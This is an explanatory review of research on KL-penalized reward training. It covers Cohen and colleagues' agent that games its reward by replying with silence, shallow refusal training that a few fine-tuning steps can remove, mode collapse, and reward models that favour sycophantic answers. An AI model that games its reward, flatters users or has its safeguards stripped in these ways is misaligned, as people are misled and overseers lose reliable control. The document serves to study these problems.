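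Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate the gap between the base model and people. Ten nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 behavior certain. They doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you", so they conclude that the agent is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because 10 nats would also let an agent fall silent in half its conversations even if real teachers almost never did, as in the earlier one-in-a-billion example.

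### Why the total matters more than the rate

Developers often log KL divergence per token, and on that measure the agents look very restrained. Their rates were 0.04 nats per token for the smaller budget and 0.08 for the larger, compared with 0.25 to 0.4 for the early GPT-2 models that wrote happy or descriptive prose.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents further on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the KL per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, so the lower rate did not make the conversations more normal. A longer conversation has more tokens after the switch, so the average KL per token can be low even when the conversation is strange almost from the beginning.

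The total KL still only limits what can happen. The GPT-2 style models had similar totals and wrote ordinary sentences, because ordinary sentences could provide what their raters rewarded. The theorem applies to the total over an agent's lifetime, which at 0.04 nats per token would reach 40,000 nats after a million tokens.

### How far the result reaches

No computer can run Solomonoff induction, and a language model is at best a crude approximation of it. Cohen and colleagues reply that Solomonoff induction represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a failure there should worry anyone whose systems are becoming more careful and open-minded. But real imitators can be overconfident instead. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, studied neural networks trained to imitate experts at tasks such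 as controlling a robot hand. The networks became almost completely certain of their predictions away from the demonstrations, where they should have been least certain. The KL penalty then grew enormous and pulled the policy toward bad guesses. Rudner and colleagues fixed this with an imitator whose uncertainty grows in unfamiliar situations. That helped the robots learn, but the theorem's reward-seeking policy exploits this same growing uncertainty.

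The experiment doesn't test the theorem's most important step, that high-scoring behavior is simple because "get the most reward" is a short instruction. Silence is simple for an unrelated reason, and it scored well only because of how this reward worked. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. The base model may also have learned the pattern from the web, which contains worksheets and templates with labels followed by blank lines. In that case, the agent found a real but irrelevant part of the training data, rather than something the model had failed to rule out. The outcome is equally bad either way for someone who wants a humanlike teacher.

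Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, defend imitation itself in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction, because no human has ever taken total control of humanity and an imitator that did so would be easy to tell from a person. They also reject the argument that, because "do this optimally" is a simpler rule than "do this as a person would", an imitator will come to act optimally. They say a model that predicted human behavior in most situations and optimal behavior in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

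The theorem's proof relies on such cumbersome programs. The two positions are compatible because a program can be very implausible without having zero weight. In the 30-bit example, the reward-seeking behavior would appear in about one in a billion samples from the imitator, but reward training can make it certain with a KL divergence of 21 nats. The same model can therefore be safe to sample from but unsafe as an anchor for a strong optimizer, so the safety of imitation does not by itself show that mild optimization is safe.

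Ordinary training might never find such a policy. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* observes that modern methods make small updates toward actions that have already worked, so a model should rarely adopt an extreme strategy unless it has succeeded with something similar. One reply objected that the KL penalty mostly keeps sentences natural and does little to limit long-term plans, so a model could write beautiful paragraphs that end in a decision to cheat. The silent teacher partly supports the post's view, since the agents found a pattern that their base model could already produce fairly easily.

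### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues would keep the KL constraint but replace the imitator with the one from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022). This imitator keeps only the leading hypotheses about the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

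Suppose two hypotheses remain, and the first has twice the weight of the second:

| | Answer | Decline | Email a stranger | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Second hypothesis | 60% | 35% | 5% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 80% | 18% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

A policy regularized toward the ordinary imitator could email strangers every time with a KL divergence of about 4 nats, but one regularized toward the pessimistic imitator could never do so within any finite KL budget. As long as the true description of the person is among the hypotheses it keeps, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. Cohen and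 colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The imitator must keep hypotheses with very little weight to be confident of keeping the true description. A person who takes a million bits to describe starts with a weight of 2^−1,000,000, and the cutoff must be lower than that. So many hypotheses would rarely agree at first. The chance of asking for help falls toward zero because the sum of its cubes is finite, but it could fall slowly enough that the imitator still asks about once in 250 steps after a million steps.

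Nobody knows how to build a practical version. An ensemble of models might approximate one, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble could miss an important hypothesis. They also accept that the method limits how far an agent can surpass people. In comments on the forum version of their paper, one reader objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. Another thought that a system might extrapolate normal behavior to new situations about as well as it extrapolates reward. The first reader replied that people can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if they wouldn't have taken the steps that led to it.

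### Later work on caution

In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) drop the KL constraint and use the imitator's uncertainty. Their agent maximizes reward. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it assigns some probability to a large negative reward, −L. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent can't rule out that −L will follow forever, so its expected reward drops. If it drops to −1, a trusted mentor takes over. With L at 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent disaster is enough to trigger the handover.

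Ebtekar and Cohen prove that with a large enough L, the agent never causes a given simple event unless a mentor has already done so. But L must double for each extra bit in the event's description, and their bound on the number of times the agent hands control to a mentor for safety grows in proportion to L. The agent is also uncomputable. It avoids beneficial new events as well as harmful ones, and it might build a successor without the same restraint.

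Other researchers have studied the drawbacks of relying on a mentor. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that under standard assumptions an agent can learn to perform well while asking for help in a shrinking share of its steps, even when some mistakes are permanent. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, lets the agent do nothing when no mentor is available. This works if some situations are familiar enough to learn from safely; otherwise, the agent has no safe way to explore.

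*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that developers could run today. It draws an answer from one of several models, then compares the probabilities that all the models assign to it. Suppose there are three models, and the developer trusts that at least two are safe. If one model gives an answer 30% of the time and each of the other two gives it 0.01% of the time, the method accepts that answer, when drawn, with a probability of only 0.1%. If it accepts nothing after a set number of attempts, it declines to answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most that number of attempts times the average risk of the two safest models. However, even harmless language models may agree too little for the method to be useful, and it would not catch a flaw that all the models share.

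Developers can also build caution into the reward model. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* found that once a reward model had learned to give unfamiliar answers low scores, policies trained without a KL penalty did better than those trained with one. Like Dai and colleagues' method, training without the penalty gives up the anchor to human imitation.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, are more favorable to KL penalties. In their model, a highly capable agent that fully optimizes an imperfect reward tends to cause a catastrophe. They prove that for some reward and some strength of penalty, an agent held near a base policy does better than the base policy, but they don't show how to find that strength. Their base policies are also harmless because they contain no information about the world, whereas the imitator in Cohen and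 colleagues' theorem already assigns some probability to a capable policy that seeks reward.

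## Comparing assistants with their base models

KL budgets and theorems limit how much reward training could change a model. Researchers can measure the actual change by comparing an assistant with its base model, if the developer has released both. In most published comparisons, the two models' predictions match for most words. This seems to support the mild-optimization view, which holds that the assistant stays close to its base model, although the amount of agreement depends on how researchers measure it, and some large changes in behavior barely affect it.

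### Where an assistant's words rank in its base model

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) collected Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers to 1,000 requests. Meta had trained this assistant with both SFT and RLHF, and it always output its most likely next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the request and the answer so far, then checked where the assistant's next token ranked among the base model's predictions.

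| Position | Rank of the assistant's token in the base model | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | First | 77.7% |
| Marginal | Second or third | 14.5% |
| Shifted | Fourth or lower | 7.8% |

The shifted tokens were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "Remember", or words of apology and refusal. Factual tokens seldom shifted. In an answer about a dog breed, the word "Chihuahua" and the dog's size and weight were the base model's first choices. The models' choices also became more similar as an answer went on. After the first few tokens, the assistant's choice ranked on average among the base model's top five.

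Two assistants trained with SFT but no RLHF, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct, gave similar results. Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat share a base model, so by this measure a model with RLHF had moved about as far from its base as one without it. This is only weak evidence about what RLHF added, because Vicuna and Llama-2-7B-Chat were trained on different example answers.

Lin and colleagues concluded that alignment training mostly teaches a base model the style of an AI assistant, while the knowledge in its answers comes from pretraining.

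### Replacing training with a prompt

If the difference is mainly one of style, a prompt that supplies the style should do much of the work of training. Lin and colleagues wrote such a prompt, called URIAL, which contains general instructions and three example answers, about 1,000 tokens in all. GPT-4 graded the results from 1 to 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT graded safety. These are the averages:

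| Base model | With a plain prompt | With URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 (SFT and RLHF) |
| Mistral-7B | not given | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

For the smallest Llama model, the prompt closed about 90% of the gap. For the largest, it did slightly better than Meta's own training.

A prompted base model has had no reward training, but approval still influenced its prompt. Lin and colleagues modeled their example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, including the numbered lists, which they suspected came from those models' reward training. URIAL therefore shows that a base model can imitate an approval-trained assistant after seeing a few samples, but someone still had to discover that people like the style.

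The result also weakened on better models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried URIAL on MT-Bench, a standard test in which each question has a follow-up and answers are graded out of 10.

| Model | First answer, URIAL | First answer, tuned version | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
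| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL has no examples of follow-up questions, which explains some of the drop. When Zhao and colleagues added follow-ups to the examples, the smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved from 5.31 to 6.44 on the second answer, but Meta's tuned version scored 7.73. Adding more examples of any kind stopped helping after 10 to 30.

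Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from how they sampled tokens. A Mistral base model that always chose its most likely token, with a penalty for repetition, scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, compared with about 7.0 with URIAL. The base model did much worse at higher randomness, while the tuned version did well at every setting. This suggests that the base model's most likely tokens already formed fairly good answers, and that training helped partly by making the model much less likely to choose other tokens.

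*In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025) tested a base model adapted to Basque, which has far less training text than English. The model scored 2.98 out of 5 with a plain prompt and 3.99 with URIAL, while the tuned version scored 4.57. URIAL nearly matched tuning on language quality and safety but fell well short on depth.

### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu et al., 2023) had earlier made the same point by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on only 1,000 example answers, with no reward training. People rated the fine-tuned model's answers at least as good as GPT-4's 43% of the time, and at least as good as those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 65% of the time. The paper proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment only teaches it which formats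 to use with users.

Human approval had already shaped the text that LIMA imitated, although LIMA is often cited as a success for imitation over reward. Of its 1,000 examples, 400 came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated questions, kept the top answer if its score was at least 10, and discarded answers with the wrong length or tone. They also handpicked 150 stories from among Reddit's most upvoted. This process resembles a quantilizer because it samples from the best-rated part of what people wrote. It produced a good assistant without a reward model, which suggests that mild selection for approval can be quite effective.

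LIMA's 1,000 examples improved the appeal of a model's answers more than its ability. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared a model trained on those examples with one trained on 1,000 math problems. The second model solved far more problems, but GPT-4o, as judge, more often preferred the first model's answers, many of which were wrong. If judges reward style this heavily, the scores for LIMA and URIAL overstate how much of an assistant's training a little imitation can replace. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) reached a similar conclusion by giving a base model only the superficial part of what an aligned model had learned. This was enough for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but the base model still trailed the aligned model on math problems and TruthfulQA.

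### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training is the clearest example of a small change with a large effect. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured the KL divergence between aligned models and their base models at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

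A few tokens are enough to make a base model refuse, because it has already learned from human writing that people who begin with a refusal rarely go on to help. Given a set of harmful requests, the Llama-2-7B base model complied 69% of the time, but only 2% of the time when its answer was made to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". A developer can therefore get refusals by making such an opening likely, without changing how the base model continues from it.

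Qi and colleagues think RLHF encourages this shortcut. The reward model scores only answers that the policy writes. Once the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, answers that begin another way almost never appear in training, so training hardly changes how the policy would continue them. The protection is weaker when an answer begins with something other than a refusal, and a few steps of further fine-tuning can remove it.

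These results support the claim that the assistant stays close to its base model, since most of the assistant's refusal comes from the base model. But they count against the safety claim, because after the opening words the assistant stays close to a model that usually complied.

Later work suggests that the pattern persists but developers can avoid it. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found that a Llama 3 assistant's divergence from its base model similarly declined with position. It also found changes to many harmless words, so safety training had altered the model's general style too. *SAVeR²* (2026) trained models to reason about safety before answering. Their divergence from the base model stayed high throughout answers to safety prompts and very low on general ones. A survey, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), cautions that the evidence for shallow alignment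 covers selected models and doesn't show that post-training affects only style.

### How a few tokens can change an answer

In Lin and colleagues' method, the base model predicts only the next token at each position, given what the assistant has already written, rather than writing its own answer. A base model answering on its own may repeat the question, invent further questions or add unrequested background. An assistant opening such as "Thank you for asking! The" rules out most of those continuations.

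Suppose a user describes a mushroom and asks whether it is safe to eat. The base model would say yes, but the assistant says no and explains why in 199 more tokens. Given the "no", the base model might predict all 199 of those tokens. The two models would then agree on 99.5% of the assistant's tokens, even though they give opposite advice.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse but Critical*, tested how much such tokens matter. They compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning on math problems, with rewards for correct answers rather than approval. SimpleRL's predictions were almost identical to the base model's at more than 98% of positions. DAPO's were almost identical at more than 83%, even though it was trained without a KL penalty.

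The researchers then had one model write solutions to problems from a 2024 math competition and replaced its choices with the other model's at the positions where the two differed most.

| Model writing the solution | Source of substituted tokens | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8% | above 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 29 (5%) | 26% | about 8% |
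| Base model | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8% | above 44% |
| DAPO | Base model | 173 (10.1%) | 45% | about 8% |

Changing one token in 25 tripled the base model's accuracy. Most of the base model's substitutes looked reasonable, but they still led the trained models to wrong answers.

Yet even where the trained models differed most from the base model, their top-ranked token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. A policy can therefore choose tokens that its base model rates as plausible at nearly every step and still produce responses that the base model rarely would. This mechanism doesn't depend on the reward being for correctness, so a reward for approval could presumably have the same effect.

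Meng and colleagues also found that SFT changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same on reasoning tasks, using Lin and colleagues' ranking method. Both results fit the earlier finding in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning tends to keep a model near its starting point. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that reasoning ability is less superficial than the earlier studies of chat assistants implied. As of late 2026, the finding that most tokens don't change has held up on newer models, but the inference that the change is superficial has not.

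### Adding up the divergence over an answer

Comparing token rankings also misses changes in probability that leave the top token the same. Suppose the base model gives its most likely token a 40% chance and the assistant gives the same token 99%. Lin and colleagues' method counts this position as unshifted, even though the chance of a different token has fallen from 60% to 1% and the KL divergence there is about 0.86 nats.

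Small divergences also accumulate, since an answer's total KL divergence is the sum over its tokens. For an answer of 500 tokens:

| Average KL per token | Total KL | Quantilizer with the same KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 nats | 1 nat | top 37% |
| 0.01 nats | 5 nats | top 1 in 148 |
| 0.02 nats | 10 nats | top 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.05 nats | 25 nats | top 1 in 72 billion |

The total divergence between an assistant and its base model can come from very few positions. If their predictions are identical at 485 of the 500 tokens and diverge by 1 nat at each of the other 15, the average is only 0.03 nats per token, but the total is 15 nats. This is equivalent to choosing from the top 1 in 3.3 million of the base model's answers.

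High token agreement between an assistant and its base model is also partly due to the predictability of text. Two unrelated language models would agree on many tokens, such as those that finish a long word or a stock phrase. A figure like 77.7% would be more informative alongside the agreement rate for two separately trained base models.

### Loss of variety

An assistant that gives the same token 99% of the time has lost variety. As early as 2022, a forum post by the pseudonymous researcher Janus described this kind of "mode collapse" in OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which answered 97 disproportionately often when asked for a random number. Many readers attributed this to RLHF before it emerged that OpenAI had made the model with FeedME, which trains models to imitate highly rated outputs.

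The argument changed after the correction but continued. One participant in a related debate had claimed that imitating highly rated text would preserve more variety than RLHF does, because the model would still be trying to match a real distribution. Another cited text-davinci-002 as a counterexample and suspected that too much fine-tuning of any kind reduces variety. But text-davinci-002 does not cleanly test that suspicion, because its training method, FeedME, also selects for approval.

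*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) traces the loss of output diversity stage by stage, using the copies of the open model Olmo 3 that its developers released after each stage. The researchers drew 16 answers to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. Three versions started from the same base model. Think learned to reason at length before answering, Instruct answers directly, and RL-Zero went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The middle stage for Think and Instruct was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on comparisons between answers without a separate reward model.

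| Version | Change in variety from SFT | From DPO | From reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 points | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

SFT caused the largest loss of variety in both versions that had it. The size of the loss seems to depend on the training examples. Think was trained on the outputs of just two other AI models. Instruct started from Think's SFT model, and training on answers from a wider range of sources restored some of the lost variety.

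The effects of imitation and approval can't be cleanly separated using the table. The reinforcement learning here rewarded checkable results and had no KL penalty, so DPO is the stage closest to RLHF. DPO removed more than a third of the variety that Instruct still had, but only about a tenth of Think's. The SFT stage mostly imitated AI models that had already been post-trained. An earlier study by Kirk and colleagues, which Karouzos and colleagues cite, examined RLHF and found that it made a model's answers more alike, both for a single prompt and across different prompts.

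Some of the narrowing is desirable because it removes wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers, 38% of the loss of diversity remained on a set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions.

In creative writing, sixteen stories from the base model amounted to about seven distinct ones, while sixteen from Think or Instruct amounted to between two and three, though with more varied vocabulary. An AI judge still preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Raters who see one pair of answers at a time can't tell that the model writes nearly the same story for everyone, so they never penalize the repetition.

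### Whether the penalty protects variety

Korbak and colleagues recommend the KL penalty partly because maximizing reward alone collapses a model onto one answer. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this reasoning with theory and experiments. Without the penalty, the variety of the model's answers kept falling as training continued, while adding the penalty preserved some of the base model's variety but lowered training accuracy.

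Reverse KL, the kind RLHF uses, is a weak measure of how much of the reference model's variety survives, because it penalizes a policy only lightly for dropping some of that model's answers. Forward KL averages over the reference model's answers and penalizes such omissions heavily. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both during reinforcement learning and found that raising β reduced the reverse KL drastically, while the forward KL fell much more slowly. A developer who looked only at reverse KL would have thought the policy closer to its reference than it was.

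GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that switching from reverse to forward KL often fails to prevent mode collapse. Under common settings, both kinds of penalty give training a narrow target, so even a run that reached its target perfectly would collapse.

The formula for the best policy under reverse KL shows how this happens. If two answers earn equal rewards and the reference model gives the first 99 times as often as the second, the best policy does too, whatever β is. But when β is as small as InstructGPT's 0.02, even a slight difference in reward changes those odds by a large factor.

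When β is small, the best policy also largely stops reflecting disagreement among raters. If 60% of raters prefer one of two opinions and the reference model gives them equally often, the best policy at β = 1 would split its answers 60 to 40, as the raters do. At β = 0.02, it would favor the majority's opinion by more than 600 million to 1.

GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a method they describe as changing the target to include several good answers. Earlier, TurnTrout and MichaelEinhorn (2023) suggested in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* that the training algorithm was responsible. They changed the update rule so that a given reward moves the policy a fixed amount from its starting point, rather than pushing it further each time. Their policies didn't collapse, but it was unclear whether training would converge.

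The accounts of Korbak et al. and GX-Chen et al. are compatible on this point. A strong KL penalty preserves variety, but at the strengths developers have found useful, the target distribution can itself be very narrow. A finished model keeps more variety than the target mainly to the extent that training stops short of it.

### Jozdien and Christiano on leaving the imitator's distribution

In January 2023, in comments under Christiano's essay on the impact of RLHF research, a researcher who writes as Jozdien argued that the difference between base models and RLHF models matters for safety. A base model's predictions reflect the world that produced its training data, so Jozdien thought one could expect them to be reasonably safe as long as nobody prompted the model with something too far from normal. Jozdien argued that RLHF removes this assurance because it changes the model's picture of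 the world in ways that are hard to foresee.

Jozdien gave politeness as an example. Real conversations are often impolite, so a model trained to make them polite must predict a world like ours except that people speak politely. That change will affect the model's other expectations about who is speaking and why. Jozdien also worried that RLHF concentrates a model on characters who pursue goals, since these tend to be the useful ones.

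Christiano replied that almost all the differences Jozdien and Janus had pointed to came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT). He couldn't see which important safety property a model would lose by predicting human demonstrators instead of internet text, and said the idea that it would lose one felt like "magical thinking". He accepted that assistants give less varied responses on many subjects, and that sampling more randomly doesn't restore the variety, but he regarded this as intended. He thought the more alarming claims about mode collapse relied on cherry-picked examples or had no data behind them.

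He did accept that models trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, which could include outputs that manipulate or harm the rater. Elsewhere in the discussion, he said the simple reason imitation is safer is that an imitator won't deliberately do what its demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained on reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it.

Jozdien conceded that the argument applied equally to SFT, saying the focus was on RLHF because Jozdien expected developers to scale it up much further. Jozdien was still more concerned about the unforeseen side effects of changing a few traits than about the pursuit of ratings. Christiano asked for a worked-out argument or direct evidence that such side effects could be catastrophic.

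The later measurements partly support Christiano's view of where the change comes from. SFT altered more tokens than reinforcement learning did, and in Olmo 3 it removed more variety than any other stage. But the measurements don't support his reassurance about that change, which assumed that SFT means imitating people in a lab. Olmo 3's SFT mostly imitated other AI models, so it could pass on whatever those models had learned from being trained for approval.

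Jozdien's worry about side effects is harder to test. A perfect predictor would also revise many other expectations on learning that a conversation was polite, so widespread change alone doesn't show that training has damaged the model. The test would have to establish whether the model made the same revisions that a good predictor would, and counting shifted tokens doesn't show that. The worry that Christiano accepted is easier to investigate because it implies that more reward training should move a model toward raters' preferences where those diverge from the truth.

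## Whether sycophancy comes from pretraining or from raters

Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, is the best-studied case in which raters' preferences can diverge from the truth. It could come from raters, because people like agreement, reward models learn this, and reward training makes assistants more agreeable. But base models also imitate text in which people agree with one another, so a model could be sycophantic before anyone has rated its answers. The source matters for the mild-optimization view because a KL penalty limits a habit that comes from raters but preserves one that comes from the reference model.

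### Agreement before any reward training

Perez, Ringer and colleagues tested this in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). In each prompt, a user gives a short biography that includes an opinion, then asks the assistant to choose between two answers to a related question. For example, a language researcher named Alice says she thinks her field is making remarkable progress, then asks whether most recent work on text generation is on the wrong track. The questions covered politics, philosophy and language research. The researchers counted how often the model gave the user's preferred answer the higher probability. A model that ignored the biography would agree with the user about half the time.

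Agreement with the user rose steeply with model size and was strong in models of 22 billion parameters or more. Training with RLHF for 1,000 steps changed the rate by less than five percentage points, and large base models agreed with the user before any RLHF. Perez and colleagues found this worrying but perhaps to be expected, because the internet contains many conversations between people with similar views.

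This result startled the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who asked how a base model could know that this particular assistant agrees with its user. In *OpenAI API base models are not sycophantic at any size* (2023), nostalgebraist put the language-research questions to OpenAI's models. The base model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time and the newer davinci-002 53.5%, and larger base models agreed no more often than smaller ones. A commenter with access to GPT-4's base model measured 56.7% agreement. Some tuned models, including text-davinci-002, were clearly sycophantic, but the earlier text-davinci-001 was much less so. OpenAI made both with FeedME, so the training data probably mattered as well as the method.

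Commenters proposed several explanations for the disagreement with Perez and colleagues, but most failed. nostalgebraist had averaged the probability of the agreeing answer instead of counting how often that answer was more likely, but switching measures barely changed the results. Adding a phrase from the original prompt, "I believe the best answer is", raised davinci's score to 56.7% and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6%. Commenters also suggested that the models with zero RLHF steps had already learned to imitate a polite assistant, but Perez had said that they had not. The remaining possible explanations are the pretraining data and the prompt. One commenter noted that people mostly agree on some websites and mostly argue on others, so a base model's answer may depend on which kind of page the prompt resembles.

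Other base models look more like Anthropic's than OpenAI's. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that larger PaLM models from Google, up to 540 billion parameters, agreed with users more, and that instruction tuning, a form of SFT, increased agreement further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on Perez and colleagues' questions, and all three agreed with the user 71% or 72% of the time.

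A KL penalty does little to stop an already sycophantic model from becoming more so. If the reference model agrees with the user on a question 72% of the time, a policy that always agrees diverges from it by only ln(1/0.72), or 0.33 nats.

### What raters and reward models prefer

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. They then looked for its source in Anthropic's helpfulness ratings. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers for 23 features, such as being more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer the rater had chosen, with 71.3% accuracy. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage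 points, and raters also favored truthful answers.

In another experiment, users stated one of 266 misconceptions and asked for a comment. Claude 2's reward model scored a sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters, who could not look anything up, also preferred corrections with explanations, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test favored sycophancy because each sycophantic answer was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts under a similar reward model, so the flattery raters usually see would probably do worse.

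Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy, and much of the apparent bias in ratings may be of this harmless kind. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, compared the answers that people preferred with the ones they rejected in three public datasets:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
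| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (users of a public website) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage in Chatbot Arena and a 3-point advantage in HH-RLHF, but a 2-point disadvantage in Community Alignment. How much raters reward sycophancy therefore depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to judge.

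In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward sycophancy more, because they believe the question's mistaken premise. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

### How prior and reward combine

Shapira and colleagues also work out when KL-penalized training makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief. Some of the reference model's possible answers endorse it and the rest correct it. The formula for the best policy then gives

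odds of endorsing after training = odds before × (average e^(r/β) for endorsing answers) / (average e^(r/β) for correcting answers)

Both averages are over the reference model's answers. Sycophancy increases if the endorsing answers have the higher average and decreases if they have the lower one. If every endorsing answer scores half a point more than every correcting answer, which means that raters prefer it 62% of the time, the best policy endorses the false belief this often:

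| Reference model | Best policy at β = 1 | Best policy at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 13% |
| 20% | 29% | 97% |
| 72% | 81% | 99.7% |

The starting odds and the effect of the reward multiply, so the result can't be split into a separate share for each. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the reward's term is 0.5/β, which is ten times larger at β = 0.1 than at β = 1. A developer's choice of β can therefore make sycophancy seem to come from pretraining or from approval, even with the same base model and the same raters.

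The reward doesn't always favor agreement. Shapira and colleagues took a set of questions that each contained a user's mistake, and had public reward models score 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it for each question. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As n increased, best-of-n sampling made the chosen answers more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

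Sharma and colleagues got mixed results when they optimized against Claude 2's reward model. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 answers made a model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to tailor its feedback to whether users liked a piece of writing. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that pretraining and SFT probably contributed. They added that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it during training.

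"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tests whether a reward model picks sycophantic answers when truthful ones are available. For each of the hardest misconceptions, it samples 4,096 answers from a model told to be sycophantic and keeps the one a judge ranks highest. With an ideal judge that always preferred the truth, the chosen answer was still sycophantic for about 25% of the misconceptions. With Claude 2's reward model as the judge, it was sycophantic for about 75%. So for at least half of these misconceptions, the reward model ranked a sycophantic answer above an available truthful one.

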